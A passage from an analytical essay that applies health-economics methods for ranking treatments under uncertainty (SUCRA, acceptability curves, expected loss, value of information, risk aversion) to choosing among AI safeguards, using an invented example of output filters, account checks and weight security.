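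A health service that wanted to approve four of the seven could look at the probability that each is in the top four. That probability is 99% for D, 86% for C, 81% for A and 72% for F, and no more than 35% for any of the rest. Similarly, a regulator that let each AI developer choose from a list of acceptable safeguards would want to know which ones are reliably among the better options, as well as which one is most likely to be the best.

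Epstein includes SUCRA in his table but rejects it as a guide to choice. F has a SUCRA of 66% and C has 63%, so ranking by SUCRA would put F ahead. F is more likely than C to be in the top two (58% against 25%), equally likely to be in the top three (63%), and less likely to be in the top four (72% against 86%). Which is better therefore depends on how much the decision maker cares about each place. SUCRA gives every cumulative probability the same weight, and Epstein points out that no theory of preferences justifies equal weights. He rejects the mean rank and the median rank for the same reason.

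Epstein suggests using first-order stochastic dominance instead of a summary number. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to be in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. D dominates all six of the others, and Epstein concludes that everyone should prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk. The test also puts C ahead of A and A ahead of G, but F could be second, third or fourth. It therefore shows more clearly than SUCRA how much of the order the ranks can settle. But Epstein's conclusion about D is too strong, because the test compares places and not amounts of net benefit, as the example of the four safeguards shows.

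### The ranks of the four safeguards

At a λ of 10, only weight security's net benefit differs between draws. It is −5 in the eight ordinary draws and 190 in the two severe ones. The following table shows how many of the ten draws put each safeguard in each place.

| Option | First | Second | Third | Last | SUCRA | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.93 | 20 |
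| Account checks | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.60 | 14 |
| No added safeguard | 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Weight security | 20% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0.20 | 34 |

The filter's SUCRA, for example, is (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.93.

The rank probabilities add two facts to the acceptability curves. Account checks come second in most draws, which distinguishes them from doing nothing. Weight security comes last in 80% of draws, behind doing nothing. Weight security would have the same acceptability curve, at 20%, if it came a close second in those draws. A developer about to spend $10 million a year on weight security should know that the money will most likely be wasted, even if the purchase is right on average.

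This warning is useful, but ranking the options by SUCRA leads to a bad recommendation. Weight security has the highest expected net benefit but the lowest SUCRA, below doing nothing. This happens because doing nothing ranks ahead of weight security in eight draws out of ten, and ranks ignore the size of the difference.

Small changes in λ can also have a large effect on SUCRA. At a λ of 19.9, weight security has a net benefit of −$50,000 in an ordinary draw, so it ranks last. At 20.1, it has a net benefit of +$50,000, so it ranks third. Its SUCRA rises from 0.20 to 0.47, and the SUCRA of doing nothing falls from 0.27 to 0. The expected net benefit of weight security rises only from 77.6 to 78.4.

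Stochastic dominance on ranks fails in the same way. The filter is at least as likely as every other option to be in the top one, two or three, so by Epstein's argument everyone should prefer it. But a decision maker who is indifferent to risk should prefer weight security, which is worth 14 more on average. In the varicose vein model both approaches favour D, which has the highest expected net benefit as well as the best ranks. Advocates of the rank table are therefore right to use it to describe uncertainty, but not to choose an option.

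### The evidence against treatment rankings

Doctors have used rankings of treatments for longer than health economists have, and some have become wary of them. Mbuagbaw, Rochwerg and colleagues (2017), in *Approaches to interpreting and choosing the best treatments in network meta-analyses*, note that two thirds of published network meta-analyses include some form of ranking. They give five reasons why a SUCRA ranking can mislead. The evidence behind it may be poor. A treatment that is best on one outcome may be worst on another. Cost and the doctor's experience with a treatment also matter. SUCRA doesn't show how large the differences between treatments are, and those differences may be due to chance.

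Their example is a comparison of six fluids for patients with sepsis. Balanced crystalloid, a salt solution, had the highest SUCRA for preventing deaths, 84.1%, followed by albumin with 74.5%. Heavy starch, gelatin and saline had between 34% and 46%, and light starch came last with 24.0%. The order is less clear than it looks. The evidence was of moderate certainty for five of the 15 possible pairs of fluids, low for five and very low for five. Only one pair, balanced crystalloid and light starch, showed a statistically significant difference. No trial had compared the two leading fluids with each other. The journal's reviewers thought readers were so likely to misread the rankings that they insisted on removing them before publication.

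Mbuagbaw and colleagues do not discuss a problem in the same figures. Gelatin's estimated effect relative to saline is 1.04, where a number above 1 means more deaths, so the best estimate is that gelatin is slightly worse. Yet its SUCRA is higher (37.7% against 34.2%). The likely reason is that the interval for gelatin runs from 0.46 to 2.32, so it could be far better than saline as well as far worse. A lack of evidence can therefore still raise a treatment's SUCRA, though less than it raises the probability of being best.

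The heart attack trials show both the fault and how much SUCRA corrects it. Urokinase had a 51.7% probability of being the most effective of the eight treatments, compared with 21.5% for tenecteplase and 18.3% for accelerated alteplase. But it also had a 14.4% probability of being the least effective, compared with close to zero for the other two. Riley and colleagues judge that the differences between the three are unlikely to matter to patients. By mean rank, which orders treatments exactly as SUCRA does, accelerated alteplase comes first with 2.3, tenecteplase second with 2.6 and urokinase third with 3.0.

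Rücker and Schwarzer conclude that SUCRA has no major advantage over looking at the intervals around the estimates. When uncertainty is symmetric, the option with the higher estimate is more likely than not to be better, even if the evidence for a difference is weak. In their invented example, treatment A has an estimated effect of 0.5 with a 95% interval from −3.42 to 4.42, and B has an estimate of 0 with an interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The intervals overlap too much to conclude that A is better, yet its probability of being better is 59%. In a network of diabetes drugs, SUCRA ranked metformin just ahead of pioglitazone, which had the same estimated effect but less evidence behind it. Otherwise, the SUCRA ranking followed the order of the estimates.

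That finding may not apply to safeguards against rare, severe harms, because Rücker and Schwarzer assumed normal distributions and did not study skewed ones. So an AI developer could not assume that SUCRA will roughly reproduce the order of the point estimates.

Rankings can also change with choices that have little to do with the treatments. Chaimani and colleagues ranked drugs for rheumatoid arthritis in a network where small trials tended to report larger effects. Rituximab came first with a SUCRA of 83.4%, ahead of etanercept with 75.9%. After the analysts adjusted for the small-trial effects, etanercept overtook rituximab, and anakinra overtook abatacept, although their SUCRAs before the adjustment were 21.8% and 59.9%. Riley and colleagues describe a network of drugs for mania in which carbamazepine was the most effective when analysts treated each outcome separately, but fell to fourth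 when they allowed for the correlation between response and dropout. Rücker and Schwarzer summarise a 2014 simulation study in which Kibret and colleagues found that when some treatments appeared in many trials and others in few, the expected ranks of the rarely studied treatments were systematically too high.

Analysts can address some of the five warnings by ranking net benefit instead of health effects, because net benefit includes cost and can combine several harms if the model measures them in the same unit. The warnings about poor evidence, chance and the size of differences still apply. Poor evidence is probably the most serious for AI safeguards, because a ranking based on guesses looks the same as one based on trials.

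### Intervals and minimum differences

Despite these problems, Dias and Caldwell still recommend reporting ranks, either in a table with intervals or in a plot of all the rank probabilities, rather than single values such as SUCRA. They also want readers to see the estimated effects alongside the ranks. Their example compares six classes of drugs that delay premature birth, plus placebo. Prostaglandin inhibitors have a 74% probability of being the best of the seven and a median rank of 1, with a 95% interval from 1 to 4. Oxytocin receptor blockers have a median rank of 6, but their interval runs from 1 to 7, so the trials provide almost no information about their rank. For the four safeguards, the interval would be 1 to 2 for the filter, 2 to 3 for account checks, 3 to 4 for no added safeguard and 1 to 4 for weight security. A reader could see immediately that the uncertainty comes from weight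 security, but not how much is at stake.

A second reply is to ask a more precise question before ranking anything. Papakonstantinou, Salanti and colleagues (2022), in *Answering complex hierarchy questions in network meta-analysis*, proceed in three steps:

1. The analyst defines a question that matters to the decision, such as whether a treatment is among the best two, or whether it beats another by a minimum amount.
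2. The analyst finds every sampled order of the treatments in which the answer is yes.
3. The share of the samples with such an order is the probability that the answer is yes.

Requiring a minimum difference between treatments can greatly change the probability of a ranking. In a network of 18 antidepressants, Papakonstantinou and colleagues asked whether three leading drugs all did better than fluoxetine, an older standard drug. The probability that all three were at least as good was 92%, but the probability that all three raised the odds of a response by at least a quarter was 45%.

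This method also shows how uncertain a complete ranking can be. Three drug treatments for chronic lung disease and a placebo can be ranked in 24 orders, and the most probable order occurred in only 28% of the samples. The narrower claim that the combination drug ranks above fluticasone, and fluticasone above placebo, held in 62%. Ranking treatments by their estimated effects may not even give the most probable order. In an invented example with three treatments, that order had a probability of 15%, while two others had 25% each.

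In the safeguards example, only two of the 24 orders occur, because weight security comes either first or last and the other three options never change places. The probability is 100% that the filter is better than account checks and that account checks are better than doing nothing. This is the most useful thing a ranking can establish about the four options, and the SUCRA values do not show it.

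Requiring a minimum difference restores some information about the size of the differences. At a λ of 10, the filter beats weight security by 25 in an ordinary draw and loses to it by 170 in a severe one. If any margin counts, the filter has an 80% probability of being better and weight security has 20%. If only margins of at least 50 count, the filter's probability falls to zero and weight security's stays at 20%. Because which option looks better depends on the minimum, the analyst should justify it on grounds outside the analysis and fix it in advance, like the range of λ.

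### Rank intervals on AI leaderboards

AI developers and researchers already publish many rankings, mostly of models. A leaderboard scores each model on the same test questions and orders the models by average score. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, notes that leaderboards typically omit estimates of uncertainty. It gives a 95% interval for each model's score and identifies the top models whose scores are too close to separate. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, also publishes intervals and treats models with overlapping intervals as indistinguishable, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Overlap is a crude test, because two scores' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant.

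Several papers put intervals on the ranks themselves. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) tests every pair of models on the same questions, corrects for the number of tests, and counts the significant differences. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better than a given model and three are significantly worse, its interval is 3 to 7. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a similar method and calls a pair unresolved when the interval for their difference includes zero. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) calculates intervals for each task and combines them into intervals for a whole leaderboard.

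Such intervals are normally valid only if the analyst fixes the number of questions in advance and computes the intervals once, at the end. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) notes that testers, because evaluation is expensive, stop early when the order seems clear and continue when two models are close, which makes the intervals invalid. It constructs intervals that remain valid however often testers check the results. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) has the same aim. A developer that tests its safeguards until the one it prefers is clearly ahead would need intervals like these.

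These methods account for the limited number of test questions, but not for uncertainty about whether the test measures the harm that matters, which would usually be the larger doubt about a safeguard. They also give a range of ranks, not the probability of each. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) comes closer to the medical practice, although it ranks security risks in AI applications rather than the safeguards against them. It compares an expert ranking with records of real incidents and reports each risk's median rank with a 90% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The interval for one risk runs from about 1 to 6, while others run from 6 to 20. The incident ranking receives only a quarter of the weight in the combined ranking.

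Published rankings of safeguards give less information about their uncertainty. HiveTrace, a vendor that runs a leaderboard of guardrails (filters that detect unsafe requests or answers), warns that its metrics are point estimates without intervals or sample sizes, so small differences in rank may not be significant. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranked the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) by the estimated cost to an attacker of reliably getting past them. The estimates were $58 for Grok 4.5, under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,000 each for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

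The announcement gives no intervals for these amounts or for the ranks. The figure for the top two is a lower bound, so it cannot show which of them is stronger. FAR.AI states that the estimates assume a low-effort attacker using its own tools, and that a model at the top is not certified secure. The gap between the two pairs is so wide that any reasonable intervals would probably still separate them. The order of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is less certain, and a rank interval would show whether the tests have settled it.

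## The case for reporting expected loss instead of probability

At a λ of 10, the output filter has an 80% probability of being best, but a developer that chooses it gives up 170 in each severe draw. Neither the acceptability curve nor the table of ranks shows this loss, but expected loss includes it. The case for reporting expected loss goes back to an argument that uncertainty should not affect which option to choose.

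### Choosing by expected value alone

*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) argued that statistical hypothesis tests are essentially arbitrary and irrelevant to decisions about treatments. Under Claxton's rule, as Dakin and Wordsworth summarise it in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, a payer should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the estimate and whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research.

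The reasoning is that a payer cannot avoid choosing, because keeping the current treatment is also a choice, and patients bear the consequences if it is the worse one. A significance test requires strong evidence to replace the current treatment but none to keep it. If a new treatment has an 80% chance of being better, and its possible gains and losses are of similar size, a payer who requires a 95% chance before switching keeps the treatment that is probably worse.

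Dakin and Wordsworth apply Claxton's rule to a Scottish trial of 580 couples with unexplained infertility. Intrauterine insemination cost significantly more than leaving couples to try without treatment. It led to six more live births per 100 women, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). An analyst who treated the difference as zero would recommend no treatment, because it is cheaper. On expected values, insemination costs £5,604 per additional birth. Surveys of what people would pay for a birth have given answers from £10,000 to £1 million, so the rule favours insemination. If 16,950 couples a year could benefit over ten years, removing all the remaining uncertainty would be worth up to £11.4 million at £10,000 per birth, so a further trial might be worthwhile even though the present choice is clear.

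With a λ of 10, the rule selects weight security from the four safeguards. It is best in only two of ten draws, but this matters only for deciding whether to pay for better evidence about the severe draws.

Claxton's rule assumes that the decision maker is risk neutral, and so cares about the average result and not its spread. It also assumes that the choice is easy to reverse, so acting now does not prevent a better choice later. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI safeguards, but they make the calculations easier to follow.

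### Calculating the loss

In each draw, the loss from choosing an option is the highest net benefit that any option reaches in that draw, minus the net benefit of the chosen option. Averaging over all draws gives the expected loss:

expected loss of option i = average of (highest NB in the draw − NB of option i)

The expected value of perfect information is the lowest of these expected losses, which is the same as:

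EVPI = average of the highest NB in each draw − highest average NB of any option

A decision maker who could learn which draw was true before choosing would pick the best safeguard in that draw, and so would get, on average, the mean of each draw's highest value. One who has to choose now can expect at most the highest mean value of any single safeguard.

| Option | Loss in an ordinary draw | Loss in a severe draw | Expected loss | Probability of being best |
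|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 25 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| Output filter | 0 | 170 | 34 | 80% |
| Account checks | 6 | 176 | 40 | 0% |
| No added safeguard | 20 | 190 | 54 | 0% |

The highest net benefit is 20 in an ordinary draw and 190 in a severe one, so it averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 190 = 54. Weight security has an expected net benefit of 34, so its expected loss is 20, which is also the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

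Each expected loss in the table is 54 minus the option's expected net benefit, so ranking by expected loss always gives the same order as ranking by expected net benefit. For a reader who already has the four expected net benefits, the expected losses add only how far the best available choice falls short of a perfectly informed one.

Plotting expected loss against λ gives a curve for each option, and the lowest curve at each λ is the EVPI. In the example, the EVPI is 6 at a λ of 2, 10 at a λ of 5 and 20 at a λ of 10. The loss curves avoid a misleading feature of the acceptability frontier, a drop from 80% to 20% at a λ of 2.31 that looks alarming. The curves for account checks and weight security cross there, each at 7.2, so a decision maker with that λ would do equally well on average with either.

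The EVPI is an upper limit on what to spend on evidence. For a one-year choice at a λ of 10, no study of how severe the risk is could be worth more than $20 million, and an imperfect study is worth less. Suppose a study classifies the situation as ordinary or severe and is right nine times in ten. The developer would buy weight security if the result was severe and the filter if it was ordinary. The developer's expected net benefit would rise from $34 million to $48.6 million, so the study would be worth $14.6 million. A study that was right only six times in ten would be worth nothing, because weight security would have the higher expected net benefit after either result. The study starts to have value when it is right more than about 63% of the time.

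Dakin and Wordsworth multiply the value of information per patient by the number of patients the decision affects. The value of a study on AI safeguards similarly grows with the number of developers who face the same choice. If ten developers faced the same choice under the same uncertainty, one study could be worth up to 200 to them together, although none of them should pay more than 20 for it alone. This is a reason for developers or governments to fund such studies jointly.

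### The charges against the acceptability curve

The strongest criticism of the probability of being best came from Bas Groot Koerkamp, Myriam Hunink and four colleagues. *Limitations of acceptability curves for presenting uncertainty in cost-effectiveness analysis* (2007) mainly objects that very different distributions of cost and effect can produce the same acceptability curve.

An acceptability curve depends on which side of the λ line each point on the cost-effectiveness plane falls, not on its distance from the line. If a new option's extra cost and extra effect both double, every point in the upper right of the plane moves directly away from the origin and stays on the same side of the line. The curve doesn't change, although twice as much is at stake. Moving points within the lower right, where the new option is cheaper and more effective, doesn't change the curve either, however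 large the saving.

Changing the invented example shows how much an acceptability curve can leave out. Suppose weight security averted only 4 deaths in a severe draw instead of 20. At a λ of 10, its net benefit in that draw would be 30, still more than the filter's 20. The acceptability curves would be identical to the originals at every λ above 2.73, with weight security at 20%. But weight security would now avert an average of 1.2 deaths, compared with 3 for the filter at the same cost, so no value of λ would justify buying it. At a λ of 10, the filter would have the highest expected net benefit, and perfect information would be worth 2 instead of 20.

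Groot Koerkamp and colleagues also object that the curve mixes the size of a difference with its precision. A 90% probability can come from a huge but imprecise gain, such as that of a promising cancer drug, or from a small, precise gain that hardly justifies the cost of introducing the treatment. If the difference in net benefit is normally distributed, a 90% probability means that the average gain is 1.28 standard deviations above zero. This could be an average gain of $128 million with a standard deviation of $100 million, or one of $1.28 million with a standard deviation of $1 million. Perfect information is worth a little under $5 million in the first case and a little under $50,000 in the second.

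This mixing makes it hard to combine a curve with other evidence or with the decision maker's attitude to risk. Groot Koerkamp and colleagues would instead report intervals for the differences in cost, effect and net benefit, together with the total EVPI. Such a report comparing weight security with the filter at a λ of 10 would give an average gain of 14, a range from −25 to 170, and an EVPI of 20. A reader could see from it that the choice depends on a few draws with large gains.

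Fenwick and Briggs (2007) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Cost-effectiveness acceptability curves in the dock*. According to Sendi and colleagues, they answered the point about doubling by arguing that the curve omits scale because any cost-effectiveness ratio does. This is correct, and the omission does no harm in a choice between two options at a fixed λ, because doubling a positive net benefit leaves it positive. But it means that the ratio has the same fault as the curve, and a decision maker who wants to know how much to spend on research still needs to know the scale.

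Sendi and colleagues offer a partial remedy, the affordability curve, which plots the probability that an option is both good value and within a fixed budget. Doubling the cost can push an option over the budget, so this curve does respond to scale. In their model of the breast cancer drug palbociclib, treating 1,000 patients on a budget of 270 million francs has just over a 20% probability of meeting both conditions, even when a quality-adjusted life year is valued at 1 million francs. But the curve doesn't answer the main objection, because it doesn't show how much a wrong choice would lose.

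Fenwick and colleagues had already defended the curve in 2004 as a step towards calculating the value of information, while accepting that measuring uncertainty is necessary for that calculation but not sufficient. The calculation doesn't require the curve, however. Dakin and Wordsworth calculate the EVPI for their two trials directly from the simulated net benefits, by subtracting one average from another, without using the probability of error.

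Al replies that the curve describes uncertainty and was never meant as a decision rule. This answers the complaint that the option most likely to be best may not be the best on average, but not the complaint that the curve describes uncertainty poorly. In the example, the same probabilities of 80% and 20% can accompany an EVPI of 2 or of 20 and opposite recommendations. Choosing the option with the highest probability is also still a common error in practice, according to *Generating, presenting, and interpreting cost-effectiveness results in the context of uncertainty* (2022), a tutorial for analysts. The tutorial calls the EVPI the only measure that fully accounts for uncertainty about a decision.

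### Showing probability and loss together

Four options fit in a small table, but an analysis of safeguards could easily have dozens if it included combinations and different strengths of each. In *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022) searched the literature for ways to show uncertainty across many options and found nine. They tried each on the draws from three published models, which compared 3 strategies (the paper gives 5 elsewhere), 37 breast cancer screening policies, and 108 schedules for scanning people after lung cancer treatment.

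The table gives their ratings of how easily a reader can understand each method and tell the options apart.

| Method | What it shows | Ease of understanding | 3 options | 37 options | 108 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability curve and frontier | Probability of being best | Good | Good | Average | Bad |
| Expected loss curve | Expected loss | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Expected benefit plot | Average net benefit with a 95% interval | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
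| Net benefit density plot | Distribution of net benefit | Bad | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Incremental benefit density plot | Distribution of the margin over or behind the best rival | Bad | Good | Average | Bad |
| Stochastic dominance plot | Cumulative distribution of net benefit | Average | Good | Average | Bad |
| Incremental benefit curve | Cumulative distribution of the same margin | Average | Good | Average | Average |
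| Return-risk space | Average and standard deviation of net benefit | Bad | Good | Good | Good |
| Cumulative rankogram | Cumulative rank probabilities | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Only the expected loss curve is rated good throughout. When many options are similar, acceptability curves give each one a low probability, because the options split the draws between them. In the breast cancer model, one policy on the frontier had less than a 20% probability of being the best, which sounds like a poor basis for a decision. The loss curves showed that the second-best policy had an expected loss at most €250 greater, so a health service could choose between them on other grounds, such as which is easier to run.

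These ratings are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. The five authors scored how easy each graph was to understand by rating their own agreement with three statements about it, and they did not test the graphs on decision makers. The ratings for telling options apart are less subjective, because they depend on how many lines are visible. The comparison is a good guide to which graphs remain legible with 108 options, but it is poor evidence about which graphs lead to better decisions.

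Wolff and colleagues think a decision maker needs both the probability and the loss, and they combine them in a heat map. One version plots the acceptability curves and colours each by its expected loss. The other plots the loss curves and colours each by its probability of being best. The second works better with many options because adding options doesn't push the loss curves toward zero, as it does the acceptability curves. Colour can't also identify the options, so the analyst has to label the curves.

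With many options, nearly all the curves in the second version were blue, the colour for low probability. To get a wider range of colours, Wolff and colleagues relaxed the criterion and counted an option as cost-effective if its net benefit was at least 99.95% of the highest. They admit that the percentage is arbitrary and that there is no consensus on a better one. Which options qualify also depends on the starting point for net benefit. More options will fall within 0.05% of each other if an analyst counts every year a patient lives than if the analyst counts only the years gained by screening.

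For a handful of safeguards, a column of expected losses and a column of probabilities can replace the heat map, because they contain the same information at a given λ.

### When the choice cannot be reversed

Claxton returned to the assumption of reversibility twelve years after his original paper. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, set out when NICE should approve a treatment, approve it on condition of research, restrict it to research, or reject it. They reduce the decision to seven questions:

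1. Is the treatment expected to be cost-effective?
2. Does adopting it involve significant costs that the health service cannot recover?
3. Does more research seem worthwhile?
4. Can that research go ahead if the treatment is already approved?
5. Will other uncertainties resolve themselves over time?
6. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
7. Are the benefits of approval greater than its costs?

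Claxton and colleagues conclude that a treatment must be cost-effective in expectation to be approved, but that this is not sufficient. If adoption has large irrecoverable costs, it may be right to restrict a treatment to research, or even reject it, although its expected net benefit is positive. They add that the highest price that justifies approval over research-only use is always below the price at which the treatment breaks even in expectation.

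This can reverse the choice between safeguards. Suppose the developer must pay for weight security three years in advance, with no refund, and a free study will show after one year whether the situation is ordinary or severe. In the first year, weight security has an expected net benefit 14 higher than the filter's. But there is an 80% chance that the study will find an ordinary situation, in which case the developer would switch to the filter and waste the 20 it had paid for the other two years. The expected waste is 16, which is more than 14, so the developer should use the filter for a year and then decide.

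Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A developer cannot take back stolen weights, and a theft in the first year might cause deaths for years afterwards. In that case the filter would lose more than 14 by comparison, and buying weight security at once could be right again. A report that recommends either course should therefore state which spending cannot be recovered and which harms cannot be undone.

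Dakin and Wordsworth describe a case where they would depart from Claxton's rule. A trial in 217 children with glue ear, a build-up of fluid in the middle ear, compared a nasal steroid with a placebo. The steroid cost £347 per additional child cured, which looks like good value to a payer willing to spend £1,000 per cure. But the analysts could be at most 65% certain that the steroid raised the chance of a cure at all. Measured in quality-adjusted life years, the steroid did slightly worse than the placebo, and it cost slightly more. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that restricting the steroid to research may be appropriate if a further trial is worth its cost, after accounting for the expense of adopting the drug and perhaps reversing that decision.

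### Risk aversion and the variability of net benefit

The usual defence of risk neutrality is that a health service makes many decisions, so it can pool the risks as an insurer does. Barnsley, Cubi-Molla and colleagues (2016), in *Uncertainty and Risk in HTA Decision Making*, accept this defence for NICE. From interviews with former committee members and a review of policy documents, they concluded that committees tend to accept a lower expected value in exchange for certainty. They found only a very small case for such risk aversion and advised committees to ignore it. The Pharmaceutical Oncology Initiative commissioned the work, and drug companies would benefit if committees worried less about uncertainty, but this doesn't affect the argument about pooling.

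That argument does depend on having many decisions with unrelated errors, which is a poor fit for safeguards against severe AI harms. A developer makes few decisions about these safeguards. If the situation turns out to be severe, it will probably be severe for all the developer's systems and its competitors' systems at once, so the losses would not cancel out.

A risk-averse developer should compare safeguards by the total burden that remains, which is the number of remaining deaths multiplied by λ, plus the cost of the safeguard. Net benefit measures only the improvement over doing nothing, and the result of doing nothing is itself uncertain, with 4 deaths in an ordinary draw and 30 in a severe one. The filter's net benefit is 20 in every draw, while that of weight security is −5 or 190, but this does not by itself make the filter the less risky choice.

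| Option | Burden in an ordinary draw | Burden in a severe draw | Average burden | Standard deviation of the burden | Standard deviation of net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | 45 | 110 | 58 | 26 | 78 |
| Output filter | 20 | 280 | 72 | 104 | 0 |
| Account checks | 26 | 286 | 78 | 104 | 0 |
| No added safeguard | 40 | 300 | 92 | 104 | 0 |

The filter averts 3 deaths in every draw, so the gap between ordinary and severe draws is as wide as with no safeguard. Weight security costs the developer an extra 25 in the ordinary draws and saves 170 in the severe ones, much like fire insurance. Its net benefit varies more than the filter's, but the resulting outcome varies less, so a risk-averse developer has more reason than a risk-neutral one to buy it.

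This supports Groot Koerkamp and colleagues' point that a risk-averse decision maker may prefer an option that is unlikely to be cost-effective in order to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. In the original example, weight security already has the highest expected net benefit, so the example doesn't test this point. Suppose instead that a severe situation had a probability of 5%. Weight security would have a 5% probability of being the best and an expected net benefit of 4.75, compared with 20 for the filter, so a risk-neutral developer would choose the filter. A developer that squared each burden, so that a burden of 200 counted four times as much as one of 100, would still choose weight security. It would do so whenever the probability of a severe situation was above about 2.4%, compared with 12.8% for a risk-neutral developer. Squaring is an arbitrary rule, but any rule that gives extra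 weight to large burdens lowers the break-even probability.

Expected loss doesn't capture this preference, because it averages the losses without giving extra weight to large ones. If a severe situation had a 5% probability, the filter would have the lower expected loss. The losses in the separate draws are more informative, because they show that a developer can lose at most 25 by choosing weight security, but up to 170 by choosing the filter.

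A disproportion factor, which lets a regulator require a safeguard even when its cost exceeds its benefit by some multiple, is one way to build in extra caution. Health economists have tried another, the risk-aversion curve that Sendi and colleagues describe. At each λ, it plots an option's expected net benefit divided by its downside deviation:

downside deviation = √(average over all draws of the squared shortfall below the option's mean NB)

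Draws above the mean count as zero, so the ratio penalises only draws below it. In Sendi and colleagues' invented example, one programme costs $90,000 per patient and provides 13 quality-adjusted life years, while another costs $50,000 and provides 10. The more expensive programme has the higher expected net benefit once λ exceeds $13,333. On the risk-aversion curve it is already ahead at $9,600, because it offers more expected return per unit of downside risk.

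The curve gives the wrong answer when applied to the safeguards' net benefits. Weight security has an expected net benefit of 34 and a downside deviation of 34.9, a ratio of 0.97. The filter has no downside deviation, so its ratio is infinite. The formula penalises weight security for ordinary draws, in which it is unnecessary, but doesn't penalise the filter for the 27 deaths that still occur in a severe draw.

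The cause is the quantity that goes into the formula. Sendi and colleagues measure the total costs and total life years under each programme, not the improvement over doing nothing. For safeguards, the equivalent is the whole outcome, which the analyst can express as 300 (the burden of a severe draw with no safeguard) minus the remaining burden. The outcomes are then 255 and 190 with weight security, and 280 and 20 with the filter. The ratios are 10.4 for weight security and 2.5 for the filter, so weight security ranks higher.

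Even this version depends on choosing 300 as the starting point. If the analyst enters the burdens as negative numbers, the ratio is −2.5 for weight security and −0.8 for the filter, which puts the filter ahead again. When the average is negative, dividing it by a larger downside brings the ratio closer to zero, so more risk improves the score. Risk models of AI harm usually count losses, so they are likely to have this problem.

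The curve also depends on which results count as bad. For palbociclib, Sendi and colleagues first penalised each treatment for results below its own mean, and the older treatment alone was preferable at every λ. When they penalised both treatments for results below the older treatment's mean, adding palbociclib became preferable above 363,000 francs per quality-adjusted life year. Another pair of cut-offs lowered that threshold to 209,600 francs. Sendi and colleagues see this flexibility as a strength because it lets decision makers express their own attitude to risk. It also lets an analyst change the answer by choosing the cut-off after seeing the results.

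A report on safeguards can avoid these choices by giving the total burden in ordinary and severe cases separately. If it gives 45 (ordinary) and 110 (severe) for weight security, and 20 and 280 for the filter, a regulator can decide for itself how much extra importance to give the 280, instead of accepting an analyst's formula for its aversion to risk.

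## The case against ranking safeguards on present AI risk estimates

The acceptability curves, rank tables and expected losses for the four safeguards all depend on the same ten invented draws. In a real AI risk model, the numbers behind the draws come largely from expert judgement. The most cautious position is therefore that nobody should publish a ranking of safeguards until there is better evidence.

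A probability of being best is only as reliable as the input distributions. If those distributions are a few experts' guesses, the probability restates the guesses with more apparent precision. A reader told that the output filter has an 80% probability of being best may take the figure for a measurement, like the share of patients who recover in a trial. It may mean only that four experts out of five expect the ordinary situation, in which the filter is best.

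Such a figure is also hard to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, contrasts AI with flood insurance. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses have left few usable records. Waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the models.

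### Errors that more draws cannot reveal

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs but not its structure, so if the model omits a route to harm, every draw omits it too. Jackson and colleagues list several ways to represent how a harm unfolds, including fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, and find no consensus on which suits which AI risk. Workshop participants also thought very detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

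In most current models, the inputs vary independently, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45.

Independence affects the size of the risk as well as the uncertainty around it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker completes each with a probability of either 90% or 50%, depending on how much the AI helps. If the two values are equally likely at each step and the steps are independent, the expected chance of completing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the probability is instead equally likely to be 90% at every step or 50% at every step, the expected chance is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.5⁵, or about 31%. Each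 step has an average probability of 70% in both cases, yet a safeguard that blocked this attack would be worth nearly twice as much in the second.

An analyst can make some allowance for such errors. Let *w* be the probability that the model's structure is adequate, and *p* the model's probability that an option is best. The overall probability that the option is best lies between *w* × *p* and *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*), because its probability of being best is unknown if the structure is wrong. For the filter, *p* is 80%, so an analyst who is 70% confident in the structure can say only that the filter's probability of being best is between 56% and 86%.

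Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models, which would narrow this range. They point out that weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of catastrophic AI risk have no such record, so the weights would be guesses too. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) proposes a stricter framework, based on Monte Carlo simulation, that treats results from a poorly calibrated simulator as bounds under stated assumptions and makes no claim about real-world frequencies. Under that framework, the filter's 80% describes only the ten draws.

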